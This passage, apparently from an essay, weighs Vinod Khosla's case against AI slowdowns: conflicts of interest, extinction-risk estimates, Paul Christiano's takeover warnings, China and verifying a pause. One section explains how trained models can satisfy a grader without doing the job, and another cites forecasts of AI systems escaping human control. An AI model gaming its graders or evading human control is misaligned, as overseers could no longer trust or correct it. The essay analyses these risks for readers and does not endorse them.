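Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this objection to Khosla by name. The Free Press Journal's *'My Investment In OpenAI Has No Impact On My Opinions'* reported the exchange. Khosla had argued against open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. LeCun called him "a great guy" but "quite paranoid about China" and "heavily invested in OpenAI", and said that his scepticism was therefore understandable. Khosla had a clear conflict of interest because OpenAI competes with free models. LeCun had one too, since Meta was giving such models away. LeCun was not defending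 effective altruists, since he said in the same exchange that AI models "are not some sort of doomsday device".

Khosla accepted the part about China but denied that his investment affected his opinions. As evidence, he said he had lobbied for a tax on carried interest, the share of profits that fund managers receive, even though his own industry's trade association opposed the tax. He also pointed out that Sun, the company he co-founded, had done a great deal for open-source software.

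The tax example carries some weight because he was arguing for a policy that would cost him money. A similar example from AI would be more persuasive, but on Altman's firing and SB 1047, his position matched OpenAI's interests. He may well be sincere, since investors often put money into things they already believe in, and he was enthusiastic about AI years before he invested in OpenAI. But sincere people can still be biased, and effective altruists are sincere too.

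The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, but Sutskever was an employee, and Heath reports that his vested shares were worth about $4 billion in November 2023. This is close to what Khosla Ventures' stake would have been worth without dilution. Sutskever still voted to fire Altman. He said he later changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed, and he testified that he had not been worried about his shares. One can doubt his testimony about the shares, but he had a fortune at risk when he voted to fire Altman, which makes it harder to dismiss his concerns about Altman as self-serving.

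Khosla's tax status, his shares and LeCun's employer are reasons to check what each man says, but not reasons to think it false. Khosla has to judge the directors' arguments without regard to their "religion" if he wants people to ignore his investment when they judge his.

### The charge reaches Washington

Khosla made a complaint that US officials later took up. In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk from AI and traced more than $1 billion in funding to a few donors. As evidence that this funding had swayed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of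 Americans.

Weiss-Blatt's map shows that a small group of donors matters a lot in this field, but not that they created the public's fears. Adelstein told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasize. China and the United States also differ in many ways besides how much Open Philanthropy spends in each country.

By 2026 officials were using the effective altruism label in disputes unrelated to extinction. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and called its terms of service "defective altruism", in a post reproduced in the EA Forum thread *Department of War*. He said he would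 designate the company a supply chain risk and bar military contractors from doing business with it. The Pentagon's top research official had already called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex", according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) did not mention effective altruism. The company said that it supported every lawful use of AI for national security except mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Many people object to such uses without having heard of effective altruism.

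## Is the risk of extinction small enough to set aside?

Khosla does not seem to have ever given a probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Instead, he ranks this risk against other dangers, and since 2023 he has ranked it near the bottom. His description of the risk has changed more than his ranking of it.

### The asteroid comparison

In the November 2023 op-ed that Slashdot excerpted, Khosla called the risk of sentient AI destroying the world "vanishingly small", like that of an asteroid hitting the earth. He rated biological warfare as a medium risk, and a technologically superior China, cyberwar, and AI that manipulates voters as large ones. A month later, according to Robison, he said that AI was about as likely as an asteroid to kill everyone and that the risk from China was "orders of magnitude" higher.

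Khosla sounds more worried in his September 2024 essay, published by Khosla Ventures. He calls a sentient, malevolent AI "probably the most significant threat AI poses" and says a "hard take-off", in which AI rapidly escapes human control, is a real possibility. Yet in the same passage he accuses doomers of "focusing on the small risks" and repeats the asteroid comparison. He may mean that a malevolent AI would be the worst outcome but is very unlikely. In his May 2025 slides, also from Khosla Ventures, he leaves out the concession about malevolent AI and calls China "the biggest risk". He was still pointing readers to the essay in July 2026, when he linked to it on X, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*.

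The asteroid comparison is helpful because scientists can estimate the risk of an impact from craters and telescope surveys. They estimate that an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens roughly once in 100 million years, which is a chance of about one in a million per century.

Almost nobody asked to estimate the risk from AI gives a figure that low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks. The superforecasters who took part, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events, gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The AI experts said 3%. Many of the experts had ties to effective altruism, but few of the superforecasters did, and even their estimate is thousands of times higher than the one for asteroids.

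AI researchers are more worried than the superforecasters. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent put the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Only about 15% of those contacted replied, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects.

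Both surveys are old by the standards of the field. The superforecasters typically expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad around 2035, and AI systems did so in 2025. That error is a reason not to rely on their lower estimate of the risk, though it doesn't prove that they underestimated the danger too.

Unlike the asteroid figure, none of these figures comes from data, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. The lack of data is a fair objection to the people who say 10%, but it is a bigger problem for Khosla, because an estimate of one in a million requires near certainty that the argument for danger is wrong, and a lack of data cannot justify that certainty.

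Some well-informed people think the fears are overblown. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in September that viewers need not fear extinction within five years, and that "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made AI's real harms worse. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic. But Marcus has long doubted that the current kind of AI is very capable. Khosla expects AI to be able to do most of the work in most jobs by about 2030 and to exceed human intelligence later, so he can't dismiss the risk for the same reason.

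### Malice and misalignment

When Khosla dismisses the risk from AI, he nearly always calls the AI "sentient", and often "malevolent". In the essay he relies on Yann LeCun, who argued that AI had no independent motivation and was a long way from sentience. LeCun may be right about sentience, but most safety advocates worry about misalignment. An AI can pursue the wrong goal without feeling anything, just as a chess program can beat someone without malice.

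Khosla also argues that there will be many AIs and they are unlikely to turn on humanity all at once. This would be reassuring if the systems failed independently. But a company may run millions of copies of one model, and rival companies train their models by similar methods on much of the same text. A flaw in one may well exist in the others.

### Understanding an instruction and following it

Khosla also argues that doomers contradict themselves. He writes that AI is either "powerful enough to understand and follow our direction" or it isn't, and that "we can't have it both ways". In his view, an AI that couldn't grasp what people want would also be too stupid to take over the world.

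The problem is with the words "and follow", because a system can understand what people want without doing it. A good tax adviser understands what legislators meant a law to do, and uses that to help clients avoid paying. AI developers train their models by rewarding answers and actions that score well with a grader, which may be a person, a test or another model. Usually the best way to score well is to do the job, but sometimes it is to satisfy the grader without doing the job. A more capable system will be better at spotting those occasions, so greater understanding may make the problem worse.

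Khosla partly concedes this when he says that a "fully independent AI" may pose larger risks, but he expects researchers to deal with them. He cites Stuart Russell's proposal to build AI that is uncertain about its objectives and so keeps asking for human approval. He also cites Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback, for the view that alignment problems are "not unsolvable" and that people are gradually tackling them.

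Christiano was an odd choice for reassurance even in 2024. In an April 2023 post called *My views on "doom"*, he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Someone can think a problem is solvable and still think people may well fail to solve it in time.

He has since become much more alarmed about the near future. In November 2026, two months after joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military.

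In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked Christiano to estimate the risk over the next year. Christiano said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk," and significantly higher if developers proceed at full speed. He thought there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and he didn't believe any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping such a system under control.

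He also gave two higher figures in the lectures. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him as saying that the most rapid path would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". He also gave a 20% chance that within a year misalignment will stop people from living normally. That figure includes collateral damage as well as death or enslavement, so it isn't directly comparable with the 10%.

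Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, and these are one man's judgements. A reader could reasonably divide them by ten, but the result would still be about 1% in a single year. Khosla also chose Christiano as an authority.

### Six million children

Khosla's question about the six million children who die every year has two numerical problems, the first of which is that the figure is out of date. If better primary care could still prevent the same share of child deaths, it would now save about three million lives a year. Vaccines, malaria nets and better treatment of diarrhoea did much to reduce child deaths without AI doctors.

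The other problem is that he compares the six million deaths with an AI that kills the same number of people. Extinction would kill everyone, about 1,400 times as many.

Suppose delaying AI by a year results in six million deaths, or 0.07% of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive. The delay would be expected to save as many lives as it loses if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points. With three million deaths, the threshold is about 0.04 points.

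Whether a delay could achieve that depends on how large the risk was to begin with. If it is one in a million, as with asteroids, removing all of it would save only about 8,000 lives in expectation, and Khosla's argument clearly holds. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, a year's delay that led to six million deaths would need to remove about a fifth of the risk to save as many lives as it lost, which is a lot to expect. At the AI researchers' 5%, it would need to remove about a seventieth.

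The sum makes several assumptions:

- AI would prevent all six million deaths as soon as it arrived, which is more than a doctor on a screen could do.
- A slowdown would delay AI medicine by the full year. It might not, since a limit on new and more powerful models would leave doctors free to use the existing ones.
- Every death counts equally. Children lose more years than adults do, so counting years of life instead would raise the threshold to roughly 0.1 points.
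- Only people alive today matter. Including future generations would lower the threshold enormously, though many people distrust that kind of reasoning.
- Only children benefit. About 60 million people of all ages die each year, and if a year's delay somehow cost all of those lives, the threshold would be about 0.7 points.
- The delay reduces the risk.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, and it is where China comes in.

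Effective altruists, meanwhile, support both causes, and many already give money to the one Khosla is asking them to care about. The charities GiveWell has recommended most highly in recent years provide malaria nets, preventive malaria medicine, vitamin A and incentives for vaccination, mainly to keep young children alive.

### China

Khosla's argument about China could hold even if he were wrong about everything else. If the risk of extinction really were 10%, and the United States slowed down while China did not, the dangerous systems would still arrive, perhaps a little later, and a government that doesn't answer to voters would control them. Americans would have given up their lead for very little safety.

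Khosla has argued along these lines since at least May 2023, as Prakash (2023) reported in *A top venture capitalist says China’s ability to take risks*. In the essay, he argues that the country that leads in AI will supply the world's free doctors and tutors, and that its economic power will give it influence over which political system other countries adopt. He imagines Xi Jinping's bots privately persuading Western voters one at a time. He also fears that a China facing an ageing population and heavy debts would become more desperate to win.

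The American lead in AI that Khosla wants to protect is small. Gordon (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*, notes that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have come close to the best American systems, often on limited hardware. If the United States alone paused for a long time, China could take the lead.

Many industry leaders now want to slow down anyway. On 12 September 2026, days after Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow development (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Sam Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*).

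Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the leading companies, and would have the US government coordinate with other democracies and then try to bring in authoritarian states. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, found that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the plan, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it. Altman stressed that progress would remain rapid, but said "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

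Altman now wants AI to advance more slowly than it could, which is awkward for Khosla, who in 2023 wanted the board to defer to Altman's judgement of risk. Khosla is not known to have responded publicly to the slowdown call or to Christiano's warning.

Recent events do support Khosla on China. Chinese researchers have pushed back against a slowdown and prefer targeted safeguards, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026). Amodei wrote on 6 December that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He thought the chances of China joining were "very low" but wrote that "we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). Khosla and Amodei therefore agree that America shouldn't stop alone, but they disagree about whether to seek a joint pause with China.

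The risk of extinction is worth examining partly because the two outcomes Khosla compares are not equally bad. In Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026), he said of the Chinese system, "I couldn't argue that that's a bad system, I just don't like it." More than a billion people live under it. A world that China dominated might still recover its freedom, which would be impossible after extinction. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would also count as an existential risk, and some effective altruists worry about this. But to rest his argument on that risk, Khosla needs to show that permanent dictatorship is more likely than extinction, and he has only asserted it.

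Racing may also fail to benefit the winner. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies to players in a game where each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back. Countries could face the same problem. But if there is a serious chance that the winner cannot control what it builds, winning is worth much less, and each side has a selfish reason to stop if it can be sure that the other will.

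Christiano makes a more practical argument that starts from Khosla's own fear of China. He thinks AI companies' security is too weak to keep their secrets. If they race to a breakthrough, China can steal it, and they will then be unable to slow down even if they see their own models going wrong. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He admits that few people share his view. Such a pause would also reduce the American lead, so the case for it depends on how much theft would otherwise reduce that lead.

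Khosla argues against treaties on the grounds that nobody can verify how AI is used, whereas the use of nuclear or biological weapons is obvious. But arms control mostly works by checking what countries build, such as by counting missiles and monitoring enrichment plants. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. This supports Khosla's pessimism about unverified promises, but not the contrast he draws between AI and other weapons.

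A large data centre is AI's closest equivalent to a uranium enrichment plant. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were being used for, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability.

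Supporters of a slowdown know that the tools to verify one are missing. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Notebookcheck reported that the signatories wanted a slowdown that countries could verify and not just promise, and that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that an agreement could be even harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear treaties. Those treaties took decades, and governments paid for years of research on how to detect cheating. Khosla wants more public money for AI safety research, and some of it could fund similar work.
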